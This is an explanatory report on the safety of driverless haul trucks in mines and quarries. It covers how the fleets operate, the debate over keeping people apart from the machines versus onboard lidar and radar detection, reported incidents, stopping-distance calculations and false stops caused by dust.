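# Driverless haulage and site mapping in mining and construction: safety and assurance

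## How driverless haulage works

An autonomous haulage system is a fleet of driverless trucks together with the map, radio network, control room and software that direct it. Most of these systems are in surface mines, where they carry ore and waste rock from excavators to crushers and dumps. Quarries and a few construction sites have begun to use them too. Ishimoto and Hamada (2020), engineers at the manufacturer Hitachi Construction Machinery, define the system by its driverless trucks and the office-based control system that manages them centrally.

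Mines suit this kind of automation better than public roads do. As Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines*, a mine's operator controls the roads, the traffic rules and the loading and dumping points, the routes repeat, and access is restricted. But water carts, graders, service vehicles, pickups and excavators usually have drivers, and most of the hard safety questions arise because these people work on the same ground as the driverless trucks.

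### One truck through one cycle

Each haulage cycle begins when fleet-management software assigns trucks to loading and dumping points, with the aim of shortening the cycle and the queues. World Coal's *The future is autonomy* describes this as routine in mines with ordinary drivers too. In the system made by the Japanese manufacturer Komatsu, a program called Dispatch makes the assignments and another, FrontRunner, guides each truck to its destination, according to Equipment World's *How Komatsu's autonomous haul trucks work* (2018).

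The empty truck drives to its excavator and, if another truck is already loading, waits its turn. It then moves, usually in reverse, to a position where the excavator can reach it, a step called spotting. Loading-machine operators create the spotting courses for the trucks and keep the loading area in order, according to Coal Age (2018). The excavator's operator then fills the truck. Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023), in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, a study for the US mine-safety research agency NIOSH, found that excavator automation had not advanced beyond functions that assist the operator.

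The loaded truck then travels along a mapped road that it shares with other vehicles. To keep them apart, the system reserves the stretch of path that the truck will drive next, called its permission line. Hitachi took its version from the railways. Hitachi Construction Machinery's *Mining 101 (chapter 3)* explains that the route between loading and dumping points consists of sections, and that a truck reaching the start of a section receives a signal on whether it may continue. Mines often have poor radio coverage, and a truck that needs permission only at section boundaries copes with that better than one that needs constant instruction. *Autonomous Haulage System for Mining Rationalization*, a Hitachi article, adds that the railway technique increases the number of trucks the system can control.

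At the end of the haul, the truck tips its load. Mining Magazine lists three ways Hitachi's trucks can do this: paddock dumping, which leaves separate heaps on open ground, tipping over an edge, and tipping into a crusher. An edge normally has a windrow, a bank of earth or rock that stops a truck from going over. The truck then lowers its tray, takes its next assignment and drives back empty.

Interruptions are common. If a vehicle or object gets in the way, the truck brakes and enters exception mode. It stays stopped and may move again once the condition clears. The controller, who supervises the trucks, handles exceptions that need a human decision.

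### The parts of the system

ISO 17757, the international safety standard for these machines (*Earth-moving machinery and mining*, 2017), has separate chapters on positioning, the digital terrain map, perception, navigation, task planning, communications, supervision and access to the operating zone. ISO published the second edition in 2019 and confirmed it as current in 2024.

A driverless truck finds its position with a satellite receiver and uses inertial sensors, such as gyroscopes, to track how it turns and accelerates between satellite fixes. To use that position, it needs a digital terrain map, which is a surveyed description of roads, edges and work areas. The truck drives by the map, the routes and speed limits attached to it, and its current task. Surveyors and controllers have to keep the map current because the pit changes daily, though Mining Technology reports that at the Yimin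 coal mine in Inner Mongolia, the trucks themselves collect map information and the map updates within minutes.

The map cannot show a boulder that fell off the last truck, so the truck uses its perception system to detect it. On most trucks this system consists of lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and radar, which uses radio waves. ISO lists four ways perception can fail: the sensors miss an object or detect it late, they register an object that does not exist, they put a real object in the wrong place, or the software misclassifies an object.

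An onboard computer uses all this information to work the truck's drive-by-wire controls, which operate the steering, brakes and engine by electrical signal. Komatsu fits its computer cabinet behind the seats of an otherwise normal cab, either at the factory or by converting a truck already in use. In 2018, a conversion took one to three weeks, depending on the truck's age. At the Roy Hill iron ore mine in Australia, 78 converted trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026).

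Position reports, assignments and permissions all travel over a radio network, usually Wi-Fi or a private mobile-phone network. Radio sometimes fails in a pit with high walls. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, Western Australia, 2015), the regulator's code of practice, recommends that an autonomous operation should be at least as safe as a conventional one even when communications drop out. The code defines a "safe state" as one in which a machine is either at rest or still running, as long as a hazardous event is unlikely if work continues.

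Control room staff watch the fleet on screens, answer radio calls from the pit and sort out stopped trucks. Estimates of how many trucks one person can handle vary widely. A controller quoted by Haight and Burgess-Limerick gave an average of 25 and called the work relentless. A Komatsu manager told Equipment World that a good operator can run up to 30 once the digging and dumping points are in the system. Nordqvist reports that the Chinese firm CiDi puts its own figure at around 100, but remote monitoring may be a smaller job than the controller's role in Australian control rooms, which includes planning the trucks' work.

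The trucks keep to an autonomous operating zone, a marked and controlled area with signs and barricades at its entrances. Staffed vehicles that enter it normally carry a site awareness system, which broadcasts their position to the control system and shows their drivers where the driverless trucks will go next. Komatsu's display shows these paths as bold coloured lines extending from each truck over an outline of the pit. Every vehicle in Komatsu's system also has an emergency button that stops all the driverless trucks at once. A person Coal Age calls the "pit patroller" drives around inspecting the haul roads and the loading and dumping areas, because the controller may be far from the mine. Rio Tinto's controllers in Perth are some 1,500 kilometres from their trucks.

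### Degrees of automation

People use "autonomous" and "driverless" for machines that work quite differently. The Western Australian code defines an autonomous machine as one intended to do its tasks "within a set of defined operations without human intervention or direct control", and a semi-autonomous machine as one that does only a portion of its tasks that way. A haul truck that completes the cycle above counts as autonomous, but only on roads that someone has mapped for it.

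Dozers are the usual example of the second. Caterpillar's semi-autonomous dozers push waste rock in bulk along planned passes, while one person supervises up to four of them and takes over when needed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick watched someone do this from an exhibition hall in Brisbane, 600 miles from the dozers at a coal mine in central Queensland. Trainees at that operation had started with two dozers and worked up to four.

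Remote control differs from autonomous operation because a person still commands the machine's movements, either within sight of it or from a desk with video screens. Mines use it for dozers on coal stockpiles, where the coal can engulf a machine and its driver. The operator is out of danger but still makes all the decisions. Both ISO 17757 and the Western Australian code largely exclude remote control.

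Collision avoidance on staffed machines automates even less. A person still drives, and the equipment warns of a nearby machine or, in some versions, applies the brakes. Komatsu's system draws a "safety envelope" around each machine and warns when two envelopes cross. A mine without driverless trucks can also use such equipment. A truck can change category during a shift, since a technician may switch it to manual and drive it to the workshop.

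Many working driverless fleets run mostly on fixed rules, with less artificial intelligence than the terminology suggests. The trucks follow a stored route, keep to the speed limit, stop at the end of the permission line, and brake if their sensors detect something ahead. A truck that brakes for any solid object does not need to identify it as a rock or a pickup. A Komatsu director told Coal Age in 2018 that the company's driverless trucks sat in the middle of a range from staffed machines to complete artificial intelligence.

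Driverless haulage software uses machine learning mainly to classify what the sensors detect, and in some newer fleets to help coordinate the trucks. World Coal reports that the technology company Huawei supplied AI algorithms for both purposes at Yimin. Engineers can check rule-based software against a written specification, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick, drawing on work by the engineer Missy Cummings, warn that systems built on machine learning can fail in unexpected ways and need new engineering processes.

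### From the first trials to 2026

The earliest driverless trucks followed a recorded route. *Vehicle Control of Unmanned Dump Trucks* describes a design in which a person drove the route once, the truck stored it as a series of points, and microprocessors then steered the truck along them. In the loading area, the operator of the loading machine controlled the truck by radio. Komatsu dates its own tests to 1990, while Haight and Burgess-Limerick put the start of development for surface mines in the mid-1990s and the first commercial fleets, in Chile and Australia, in 2008. Coal Age dates the Chilean fleet to 2007. Caterpillar followed with six commercial trucks in 2013 and had more than 150 at work five years later, according to Caterpillar (2018). In *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites*, Robarts (2025) attributes slow early growth to high capital costs, patchy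 connectivity, difficulty fitting new systems to old ones, and doubtful returns for smaller mines.

Then China began to buy. The table gives the worldwide count of autonomous haul trucks at surface mines, with the two largest national fleets.

| Date | World | China | Australia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,070 | not given | 706 | Haight and Burgess-Limerick |
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 562 | 927 | Mining Technology |
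| July 2025 | 3,832 | 2,090 | 1,024 | Mining Technology |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | 3,843 | not given | GlobalData |

The last three rows come from the research firm GlobalData, whose latest count is in *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026). That count is probably the best available for late 2026, but it includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have drivers. Other counts for China are higher. *Autonomous electric trucks drive China's shift to smart, green mining* gives a China National Coal Association figure of more than 4,000 vehicles in open-pit coal mines in 2025, up from 88 in 2020. Manufacturers' totals are higher again. EACON says it has delivered over 3,000 trucks, according to the trade magazine Skillings, and CiDi told Rollins it had delivered more than 1,900. But as Skillings cautions about CiDi, these are cumulative shipments, and nobody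 has audited how many of the trucks are working.

Forecasts of the number of driverless trucks have been both too low and too high. In 2025 Mining Technology expected close to 5,000 worldwide by the end of 2030, but the count passed that within a year. The coal association expected 10,000 in China alone by 2026, The Express Tribune reported, more than double the number GlobalData found there in July.

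Caterpillar and Komatsu built 74 per cent of the trucks of known make in GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, July 2024* (2024). Two years later the Chinese makers Tonly and LGMG were ahead of both. This shift matters for judging safety because about two thirds of the trucks are now in China, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick, who searched internationally, could get detailed incident reports only from Australia.

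Driverless trucks now also come in smaller sizes. In 2022, Moore wrote that practically the whole market consisted of large rigid trucks running Caterpillar's or Komatsu's system. The number of these large trucks is still growing. Pitts reports that Komatsu's 1,000th, with a 290-tonne payload, went to a gold mine in Nevada in April 2026. By contrast, the hundred driverless trucks that started work at Yimin in 2025 carry 90 tonnes each and have no cab, according to China Daily's *Electric trucks make mining safer in China* (2025).

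Quarries tend to need small fleets of small trucks. Chen and colleagues describe a limestone quarry in Shanxi that runs eight. Volvo's driverless trucks have hauled more than a million tonnes at the Brønnøy Kalk quarry in Norway, according to Skillings, and in 2025 the building-materials group Heidelberg Materials agreed with the Californian firm Pronto to equip more than 100 trucks at its sites over three years. Coal mines still have the most driverless vehicles. CNMRA, a Chinese mining-industry site, classes 27 per cent of China's driverless mining areas as non-metal mines other than coal, but coal mines took 80 per cent of the vehicles.

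### Four views of what makes a fleet safe

The people who build, run, regulate and study these fleets disagree about what makes one safe. Some put separation first, keeping people and staffed machines out of the areas where driverless trucks move. Others rely on onboard detection because they expect that someone will eventually be in the wrong place, and the truck must then detect them and stop. Specialists in functional safety, the discipline of making safety functions work reliably enough, want proof that each function a life depends on, such as braking or the emergency stop, will work when needed. Haight and Burgess-Limerick argue that people and machines form a single system that can hurt someone even when no part of it has broken, so the analysis must cover screens, workload and misunderstandings as well as faults.

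## The case for keeping people and driverless machines apart

A driverless truck cannot hit someone who is nowhere near it, even if the lidar is dirty, the software has a fault or the radio network is down. This is the main reason many people who run and regulate these fleets put separation first. Complete separation keeps people out of situations where their safety depends on the truck's brakes and sensors working.

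Safety engineers reach the same preference through the hierarchy of control, a general ranking of protective measures. Removing the hazard ranks first, followed by replacing it with something less dangerous, then engineering measures such as barriers. Rules, signs and training, known as administrative controls, rank lower because they depend on people following them. Protective equipment such as helmets comes last.

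Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum applied this ranking to driverless machines in its 2015 code of practice. The department wrote the code with mine operators and manufacturers, and the state's regulator was still publishing it in February 2025. The department's examples of primary controls include stopping work in bad weather, giving people not involved in the driverless work an alternative route, and slowing or rerouting the trucks. Contingency controls, such as a system that fails to a safe state, limit the harm if an incident happens.

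The code recommends separating the driverless fleet from staffed operations "where possible" and considering separate roads for light vehicles such as pickups. It also gives mine designers much of the responsibility for safety, on the grounds that manufacturers already try to make the machines safe, so the best way to cut the remaining risk is to plan for fewer encounters between machines and people. For example, a planner can place the fuel bay and meal room outside the autonomous operating zone before construction, so that people don't have to cross the zone to eat.

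Newer advice on mine traffic in general also puts separation first. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety's *Road and traffic management at Western Australian mines* (2026) recommends keeping light vehicles away from areas where heavy ones operate, because a heavy vehicle can crush them. It recommends flashing beacons, flags and reflective markings where a mine cannot keep the two apart.

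### Clearing the area completely

Underground mines with driverless loaders come closest to full separation. These loaders scoop up broken ore, carry it along a tunnel and tip it. Usually a person in a control room fills the bucket by remote control, and the machine then drives itself to the dump and back. Haight and Burgess-Limerick report that mines now normally clear all other equipment and everyone on foot out of the loaders' area. The Finch diamond mine in South Africa was using an access control system for this purpose by 2006.

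Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries from these loaders at the 50 or more mines that have installed them, and they think isolation is probably part of the reason. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because their detailed incident records came only from Australia and automation had also taken the driver, the person most exposed to a crash, out of the cab.

Isolation also has drawbacks. When the Northparkes mine in New South Wales prepared for driverless loaders, its staff realised that nobody could enter or even pass through a loading section while the machines were running. This restriction affected many other jobs underground. A closed entrance also does not protect someone already inside. Haight and Burgess-Limerick mention incidents in which automated equipment started up in an isolated area while people were still at another of its working faces.

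Some trade unionists want a similar rule above ground. Jason Hill, a safety and health representative of Australia's Mining and Energy Union, said that no vehicle, "autonomous or otherwise", should be operating while a mine worker is on the ground in the area. He was responding to an incident at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland, where a driverless truck hit an excavator. Nobody was hurt, but according to *Implications of an autonomous truck incident* in Australia's Mining Monthly, the excavator's operator had left the cab during a communications failure and was on the way back when the connection returned and the truck began to reverse.

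Queensland's chief inspector of coal mines, Jacques le Roux, said the incident involved no defect in the equipment. That arguably supports Hill's case, since a truck in working order had started moving with a person on foot nearby. But how much the rule disrupts work depends on what counts as "the area". The rule stops a truck or two for a few minutes if the area is the ground around one excavator, but it stops production whenever a single fitter is on foot if the area is the whole pit.

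Hill also wanted Queensland to update its coal mine safety law for driverless machinery. Peter O'Loughlin, a senior mines inspector in Western Australia, shares the aim of keeping people away from the machines and has encouraged what he calls "zero entry mining". But he prefers to regulate by risk, without prescribing how each mine should achieve that aim.

### The layers in a surface mine

An open pit is harder to clear of people than a tunnel, so surface mines let some people in and try to keep them apart from the driverless trucks.

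The zone's boundary is marked on the ground and also set in the control software. For restricted areas in general, the Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety prefers hard barriers such as windrows to cones or bollards. In May 2018, an error in the software boundary let a driverless drill rig cross a line of cones into an area where people were drilling. Workers saw the rig and called the control room, and it stopped about 15 metres from a staffed drill. Haight and Burgess-Limerick found this incident in the Western Australian regulator's database.

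Access controls limit which people and vehicles may cross the boundary. Fortescue, which runs one of the larger Australian fleets, told Australia's Mining Monthly that it admits only appropriately trained people and specially fitted vehicles. A vehicle without a site awareness system may enter behind an escort that has one. Entry requests go to the control room. Controllers told Haight and Burgess-Limerick that these requests interrupt work that needs sustained concentration.

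Inside the zone, the control system sets a protective boundary around the reported position of each staffed vehicle. In incident reports, this is called an "avoidance boundary" or a "safety bubble". If the boundary crosses a driverless truck's permission line, the truck brakes, even if its own sensors have not yet detected the vehicle.

This protection lasts only as long as the vehicle's equipment is active. In December 2019, two workers went to move two driverless trucks that had lost communication and were stopped in exception mode. When the light vehicles around the trucks were no longer active in the system, the light vehicles' protective boundaries disappeared and the trucks resumed operating. One worker had just entered a cab and braked. The other was about to climb aboard and had to step out of the way.

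The entry permit at one Western Australian mine required light vehicles to give way to driverless trucks. The Department of Local Government, Industry Regulation and Safety recommends that vehicles ideally have priority over people on foot at marked crossings, the reverse of what most pedestrians are used to in town.

When people need to work somewhere for some time, for example around an excavator, they can lock the area by pressing a button in a light vehicle. The control system then keeps driverless trucks out. Pascoe and colleagues analysed BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine and found that the lock kept trucks out of locked areas (quoted in Haight and Burgess-Limerick). But trucks drove into areas that people had forgotten to lock, or where they had not pressed the button properly.

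### One pickup at an intersection

Suppose a fitter is driving a pickup to repair a pump on the far side of a haul road. As the pickup nears an intersection, an empty driverless truck is approaching at 40 km/h and is about to turn across the pickup's path.

At the zone entrance, the fitter asks for permission and the controller checks that the pickup appears on the system. If the fitter skips this step and the pickup has no site awareness system, several layers fail together. The fitter has no display, and the control system has no position for the pickup and puts no protective boundary around it. Only the truck's own sensors and the fitter's eyesight are left. Counting the layers can therefore make the zone seem safer than it is. Haight and Burgess-Limerick heard of a service vehicle that travelled through a zone without the equipment or an escort. At Jimblebar, an escort vehicle broke down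 and left the vehicle it was escorting with less protection.

If the pickup does have the equipment, its screen shows the truck's permission line turning across the intersection. The fitter should stop and give way. Some drivers misread the display, and some may trust the truck to stop. In January 2018 a light vehicle at a Western Australian mine drove through an intersection in front of a turning truck and passed within 10 metres of it. The truck braked. The light vehicle's driver did not report the event, but replays from the truck revealed it.

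If the fitter keeps going, the pickup's protective boundary crosses the permission line and the truck brakes. Whether it stops in time is a matter of distance. At 40 km/h a truck covers about 11 metres per second. Assume, purely for illustration, that the system takes one second to react and that the brakes then reduce the truck's speed by 2 metres per second every second:

- Distance covered before braking starts: about 11 metres.
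- Distance covered while braking: 11.1² ÷ (2 × 2), or about 31 metres.
- Total: about 42 metres.

If a wet road halves the braking, the total stopping distance rises to about 73 metres. The boundary has to reach the permission line while the truck is still at least that far from the pickup. A fitter who pulls out late can be hit even if every safety layer works as designed. In one reported near miss at a Y-shaped intersection, a light vehicle's boundary crossed the lane of an empty truck, and the two vehicles stopped about four metres apart.

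If the pickup's position is missing or wrong, the truck has to detect the pickup with its own sensors, which usually leaves less room to brake. The fitter can also press the emergency button, but only after noticing the danger, and the truck still needs the same distance to stop.

Among 53 driverless truck incidents in the state's database for January 2010 to May 2021, Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 18 in which a staffed vehicle entered a truck's permission line and the truck braked. Seven of the 18 ended in a collision, including one with a water cart in 2014 that began with a mismatch between the map and the ground. Mines report the serious cases, and a truck that stops well short of a pickup is unlikely to appear in the database, so seven in 18 is not the rate at which the layers fail.

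### The people who have to go in

The main objection to relying on separation is that a working pit needs people in it to inspect and repair the roads, control dust, clear spilled rock around the excavator and fix whatever breaks. The NSW Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) notes that people may still be in the zone even when nobody is on board the machines. It adds that inspections, maintenance and repairs are meant to keep the workplace safe and the driverless machines working correctly. If a mine banned this work to achieve perfect separation, its roads would soon deteriorate and its trucks would become less reliable.

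Some of these people also work very close to the trucks. At Jimblebar, clean-up machines had the most incidents. The control system could switch the trucks' lane from one side of the excavator to the other, and dozer operators who were not watching their displays found trucks arriving in their work area.

Supporters of separation reply that a mine can control entry through procedures. People can ask permission, travel with an escort, lock the area and leave when they have finished. For emergencies, the Department of Mines and Petroleum, Western Australia, recommends procedures to isolate all or part of the zone and shut down the machines. The autonomous mining team should brief rescuers before they enter, and one of its members may need to escort them.

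This reply is sensible, but it loses much of the original argument's strength, because keeping everyone out removes the hazard. An escort or a give-way rule is an administrative control, near the bottom of the hierarchy of controls, and it fails when someone forgets it or makes a mistake.

In May 2019, a semi-autonomous dozer reversed into a staffed excavator at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales. The mine had a rule that staffed machines should not work in a strip where a semi-autonomous dozer was active. The excavator operator was clearing loose rock from the pit wall, with a windrow between the excavator and the dozers. As the work moved along the wall, the excavator passed the end of the windrow and entered an active strip, where the dozer hit it. The dozer kept driving toward its programmed position and stopped about 14 seconds after first contact. The excavator operator was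 unhurt. No collision avoidance system was operating, so beyond the windrow the rule was almost the only safeguard.

The NSW Resources Regulator expects mines to plan for such mistakes. A mine's risk assessment has to cover every foreseeable encounter, including one with an unauthorised pedestrian, and the regulator takes a death as the reasonable worst case. The regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025) lists separation as one of five critical controls against collisions involving autonomous equipment. The others are the design of the mine's roads and work areas, proximity detection and collision avoidance, fit-for-purpose autonomous systems, and effective isolation of the machines' energy.

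Mines could also automate more of the vehicles that bring people into the pit. *Machine Situation Awareness (MSA)*, a presentation by the NIOSH engineer McNinch, lists light vehicles, water trucks, dozers and drills among the machines now becoming autonomous. Each driverless water truck takes one driver out of the zone. Fitters benefit less, because they will have to approach the water truck too when it breaks down.

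Haight and Burgess-Limerick found that most early adopters kept driverless and staffed trucks apart, while more recent installations tend to mix them. One operator said its haulage routes were too complex to keep the two fleets separate while it converted 82 trucks. A new Australian coal mine chose driverless trucks for waste rock and staffed trucks for coal. The two fleets go to different diggers and dumps, but they share the main haul roads.

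## The case for machines that detect people and obstacles themselves

The excavator at Wilpinjong entered the dozer's strip despite a windrow and a rule meant to keep it out, and supporters of onboard detection expect similar breaches in every zone eventually. They want each machine to detect whatever is in its way and stop, even if the control system has no record of it.

Electronic tags have gaps too. *Earth-moving machinery* (ISO, 2022), the first part of the collision-avoidance standard ISO 21815, distinguishes systems that detect any object, for example by camera or radar, from systems that detect only objects carrying a device such as a radio tag. Unlike a camera, a tag system can work through dust and around corners, but it can't detect a boulder or a visitor who left their tag in the site office.

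The case for machines that detect people and obstacles themselves is strongest where people work on foot. A mine can keep nearly everyone in vehicles and fit those vehicles with equipment. On a building site, surveyors, labourers and delivery drivers walk around the machines all day, and keeping them all clear of each machine would stop the job.

In *How Do Autonomous Haul Trucks 'See'?* (2026), Applied Intuition, which develops self-driving software, argues for onboard detection in quarries and on construction sites. It complains that many existing systems avoid the problem by following satellite waypoints without detecting what is in the way. In Caterpillar's *How Does an Autonomous Truck See?* (2022), company consultant Jagath Samaraweera says lidar is a big part of what makes it safe for driverless trucks to work around people. Both firms have products to sell, but there is a good engineering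 reason for onboard detection. The sensors, computer and brakes are all on the truck, so they can still stop it when the radio network is down or the map is wrong.

### Collision avoidance on staffed machines

Staffed machines need some of the same equipment, because a driver high up in a cab cannot see all the ground nearby, even with mirrors. *Earth-moving machinery* (ISO 16001, 2017) covers both cameras for the driver and detection systems that sound an alarm. The alarm must sound within 300 milliseconds of an object entering the detection zone. These systems are fairly crude, since they warn about anything in the zone, whether or not the machine is about to hit it.

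ISO 21815 covers the next two steps up. A collision warning system estimates the risk from the positions and movements of the machine and the object, and warns the driver only if a collision looks likely. A collision avoidance system also slows the machine, stops it or prevents it from moving off. The standard does not cover steering around an obstacle.

Products labelled "collision avoidance" can prevent very different collisions, so a buyer has to ask which ones each product covers. Under ISO's classification, one system may only keep a parked machine from setting off, and another may only keep an excavator from swinging. A third may work in every direction but only at manoeuvring speeds, for example below 10 km/h. A system for travel speeds may cover only the ground in front of the machine.

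The sensors and the truck often come from different companies. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery*, part ISO/TS 21815-2, defines the signals an add-on device can use to make a machine slow down, stop or stay put. Hexagon, a measurement technology company, launched a new system of this kind for surface mines in September 2026, according to *Tech company Hexagon launches autonomous vehicle intervention system at global scale* (Arnoldi, 2026). *Hexagon launches next-generation vehicle intervention system* (Mitra, 2026) reports that it can control a vehicle's propulsion and braking when the vehicle breaches set safety thresholds. Caterpillar will make collision warning and mitigation standard on most of its new construction machines from 2027, according to *Caterpillar Makes Its Collision Warning Technology Standard. Other Brands Should Follow* (Gribbins, 2026). Depending on the machine, the equipment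 includes radar, smart cameras and emergency braking.

This evidence does not prove that driverless trucks can rely on the same technology. ISO leaves responsibility for safe operation with the driver, on the grounds that current systems cannot prevent a collision in every situation. A system that misses one person in twenty would be well worth having on a staffed truck, because it would detect people the driver overlooked, and the driver would notice many of the people it missed. It would be unacceptable as the only protection on a driverless truck.

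### What each sensor contributes

Lidar is usually the main sensor. The unit that Caterpillar described in 2022 has 64 lasers that together fire more than a million times a second, while the whole device turns ten times a second. Each reflection gives the position of one point on a surface, and the points form a three-dimensional picture called a point cloud. Lidar works in the dark and measures distance and shape well. But some materials absorb most of the laser light, and Applied Intuition warns that their reflections can be too weak for the system to register an obstacle.

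Cameras record colour and texture, which help software distinguish a person from a rock of the same size. They are weaker in low light and poorer at judging distance.

Radar uses the Doppler effect, the change in frequency of the reflected radio waves, to measure how fast an object is approaching or receding. Its waves also pass through dust, fog, rain and smoke, as IOM3's *Dusting down mining technology* notes. But most radars return few points. *Synthesizing and Identifying Noise Levels in Autonomous Vehicle Camera Radar Datasets* (2025) reports that the 67 best detection methods on nuScenes, a widely used set of city driving data, all used lidar.

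The radar maker indurad rejects the comparison with cars. International Mining's *First autonomous mining truck without optical perception using indurad technology is operational* reports the company's claim that its mining radar produces a much better point cloud than cheap automotive units, and says its technology is on a driverless truck with no optical sensors. Another manufacturer calls lidar, an optical sensor, the best perception system available. Both companies are describing their own products, so a mine choosing between them would want both tested in the same dusty conditions.

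Most developers combine sensors so that one can cover for another, but merging the data is harder than installing the sensors. Applied Intuition wrote in June 2026 that current mining vehicles already carried radar, but that the software for merging radar data with the rest was less developed than the software for lidar and cameras. Full integration was a later milestone in several of its programmes, so the software made the least use of radar, the sensor that copes best with dust.

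*Autoware in Construction* (Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues, 2026) describes how a large construction dump truck processes lidar data. The researchers adapted Autoware, an open-source driving system written for public roads. The software first flags weak reflections that may come from dust and merges the points from all the truck's lidars. Then it separates the ground from whatever stands on it, discards the flagged points above the ground and passes the rest to an object detector.

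The detector could be a simple rule, such as braking for any cluster of points above a certain height. A learned detector learns its criteria from thousands of labelled examples. It draws a box around each object and gives it a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. The truck can then keep a wider distance from a person than from a rock, and drive through a dust cloud that would trigger the simple rule.

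However, a learned detector has classes only for the kinds of object in its training data. The standard Autoware model that Otsuki and colleagues describe recognises cars, trucks, buses, bicycles and pedestrians, but has no class for excavators, traffic cones, rocks or windrows. Data from construction sites is scarce, and most off-road datasets come from small vehicles, whose sensors sit much lower than those on a haul truck.

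### How the sensors fail

The software may mistake a dust cloud for a solid object, or the cloud may hide a real one. *Ghost Detection Using Spatial Features-Intensity Fusion for Autonomous Mining Trucks* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) calls the first error a ghost detection and reports large numbers of them in open pits. Adding a camera does not necessarily help, because dust also blocks visible light. *A Robust Camera-LiDAR Fusion Framework for 3D Object Detection in High-Dust Environments* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that existing methods of combining camera and lidar data were prone to both errors on dusty mine roads.

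Otsuki and colleagues reduced the problem in two ways. A laser pulse that passes through dust can produce several echoes. They set the lidar to keep the farthest echo instead of the strongest, so that it recorded more of what lay behind the cloud. They also removed faint points above the ground, since dust reflects weakly. In their experiment, a mannequin and some traffic cones behind the dust reflected strongly enough to survive the filter. That is a good sign, but the filter depends on people reflecting more light than dust does, and a person in dark, dirty clothing might not, even though the mannequin did.

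Rain creates mud, which covers the sensors, and puddles, which can look like obstacles or holes. The lidar maker Ouster says that dust, mud and puddles in Chinese open pits can lead to false identification and emergency stops. Lighting is also a problem for cameras. Rahman, Jewel and Madria (2026), in *Future Mining*, list headlight glare, dust and fog among the things that routinely reduce visibility on surface haul roads.

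Vibration distorts the lidar's picture. One turn of the Caterpillar unit takes a tenth of a second, and if the truck bounces during that time, points from the same flat road end up at different heights. The software has to correct for the movement, but vibration also degrades the motion sensors it relies on. A badly aligned sensor also distorts the picture. An error of one degree puts an object 67 metres away more than a metre to one side, which can be enough to move a person out of the truck's path on the computer's map. Contractors often have to take large trucks apart to transport them, so technicians must check the sensors again on site.

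Software can miss small objects when it separates obstacles from the ground. Otsuki and colleagues found that, on rough terrain, one setting of the usual Autoware filter treated bumps as obstacles, while another treated rocks as ground. A newer method, GSeg3D, did better in their comparison. Even if the software separated objects from the ground perfectly, it would still have to judge what the truck can drive over or through, because a truck may be able to drive through a rut 30 centimetres deep but should avoid a rock 30 centimetres high. Someone who has fallen over is also a low object on the ground, and the software must never classify that person as terrain.

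No onboard sensor reliably detects a person standing behind a parked grader. The truck's body also creates blind spots, and sensing is often weaker to the rear than ahead. A working tag is better in these situations, which is a good reason to keep both tags and onboard sensors.

### How far ahead a truck must detect

Detection is useful only if the truck has room left to stop. The stopping distance worked out earlier for the pickup at the intersection follows a simple formula:

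*d = vt + v² ÷ 2a*

Here *v* is the speed in metres per second, *t* is the delay in seconds and *a* is the braking rate in metres per second squared. With a delay of half a second, instead of the full second assumed there, a truck at 40 km/h travels 5.6 metres before it starts to brake. Including that distance, it needs about 36 metres to stop at 2 m/s² and about 67 metres at 1 m/s².

| Speed | Total at 2 m/s² | Total at 1 m/s² |
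|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 10 m | 18 m |
| 40 km/h | 36 m | 67 m |
| 60 km/h | 78 m | 147 m |

The lower braking rate is realistic. On a 10 per cent downhill slope, gravity reduces a truck's deceleration by about 1 m/s², so brakes that slow it at 2 m/s² on the flat achieve only half that on the ramp. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2023), the part of ISO 21815 on forward and reverse motion, gives an illustrative example with even weaker braking. A truck going down such a slope at 40 km/h needs 130 metres to stop once braking begins. The example allows another 2.8 seconds for the system to detect the object and for the response to start, which adds 31 metres. A driverless truck could save most of the 31 metres by reacting faster than a person, but it would still need 130 metres to brake.

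The sensor's range has to exceed these distances, with a margin for measurement error and for clearance around the person. The range on a data sheet also doesn't show how many points the sensor will return from an object at that distance. If the Caterpillar lidar spreads a million firings a second evenly over its 64 lasers and ten turns, neighbouring points from one laser are about 27 centimetres apart at 67 metres. Each laser that crosses a person half a metre wide then returns about two points per turn at 67 metres and about one at 130 metres. A rock 30 centimetres wide returns only about one point per laser per turn at 67 metres, and the software has to decide whether that point is a real obstacle.

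An approaching vehicle reduces the distance available for stopping. A truck that needs 36 metres to stop takes about six seconds, and in that time a pickup approaching at 40 km/h covers another 67 metres. The truck would have to detect the pickup from more than 100 metres away to stop before they meet.

Where people may be hidden, the distance at which they could appear limits the truck's safe speed. If someone could step out from behind a stockpile 20 metres ahead, the truck can stop in time only if it is travelling below about 29 km/h at the better braking rate, or 21 km/h at the worse one. A better detector would not raise these limits. The truck has to slow down wherever it cannot detect far enough ahead, as a careful driver would.

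### The cost of stopping for nothing

If haul trucks braked at every doubtful sensor reading, they would surely detect almost everyone. But they would also stop so often that the haul road would fill with stationary trucks, and mines would soon turn the sensitivity down.

When Caterpillar first bought its lidar, the trucks stopped nearly 200 times a day for dust, Samaraweera said. Even a detector that is rarely wrong could cause that many false stops. If the software makes a decision ten times a second for 20 hours a day, it makes 720,000 decisions, and one error in every 3,600 would produce 200 false stops.

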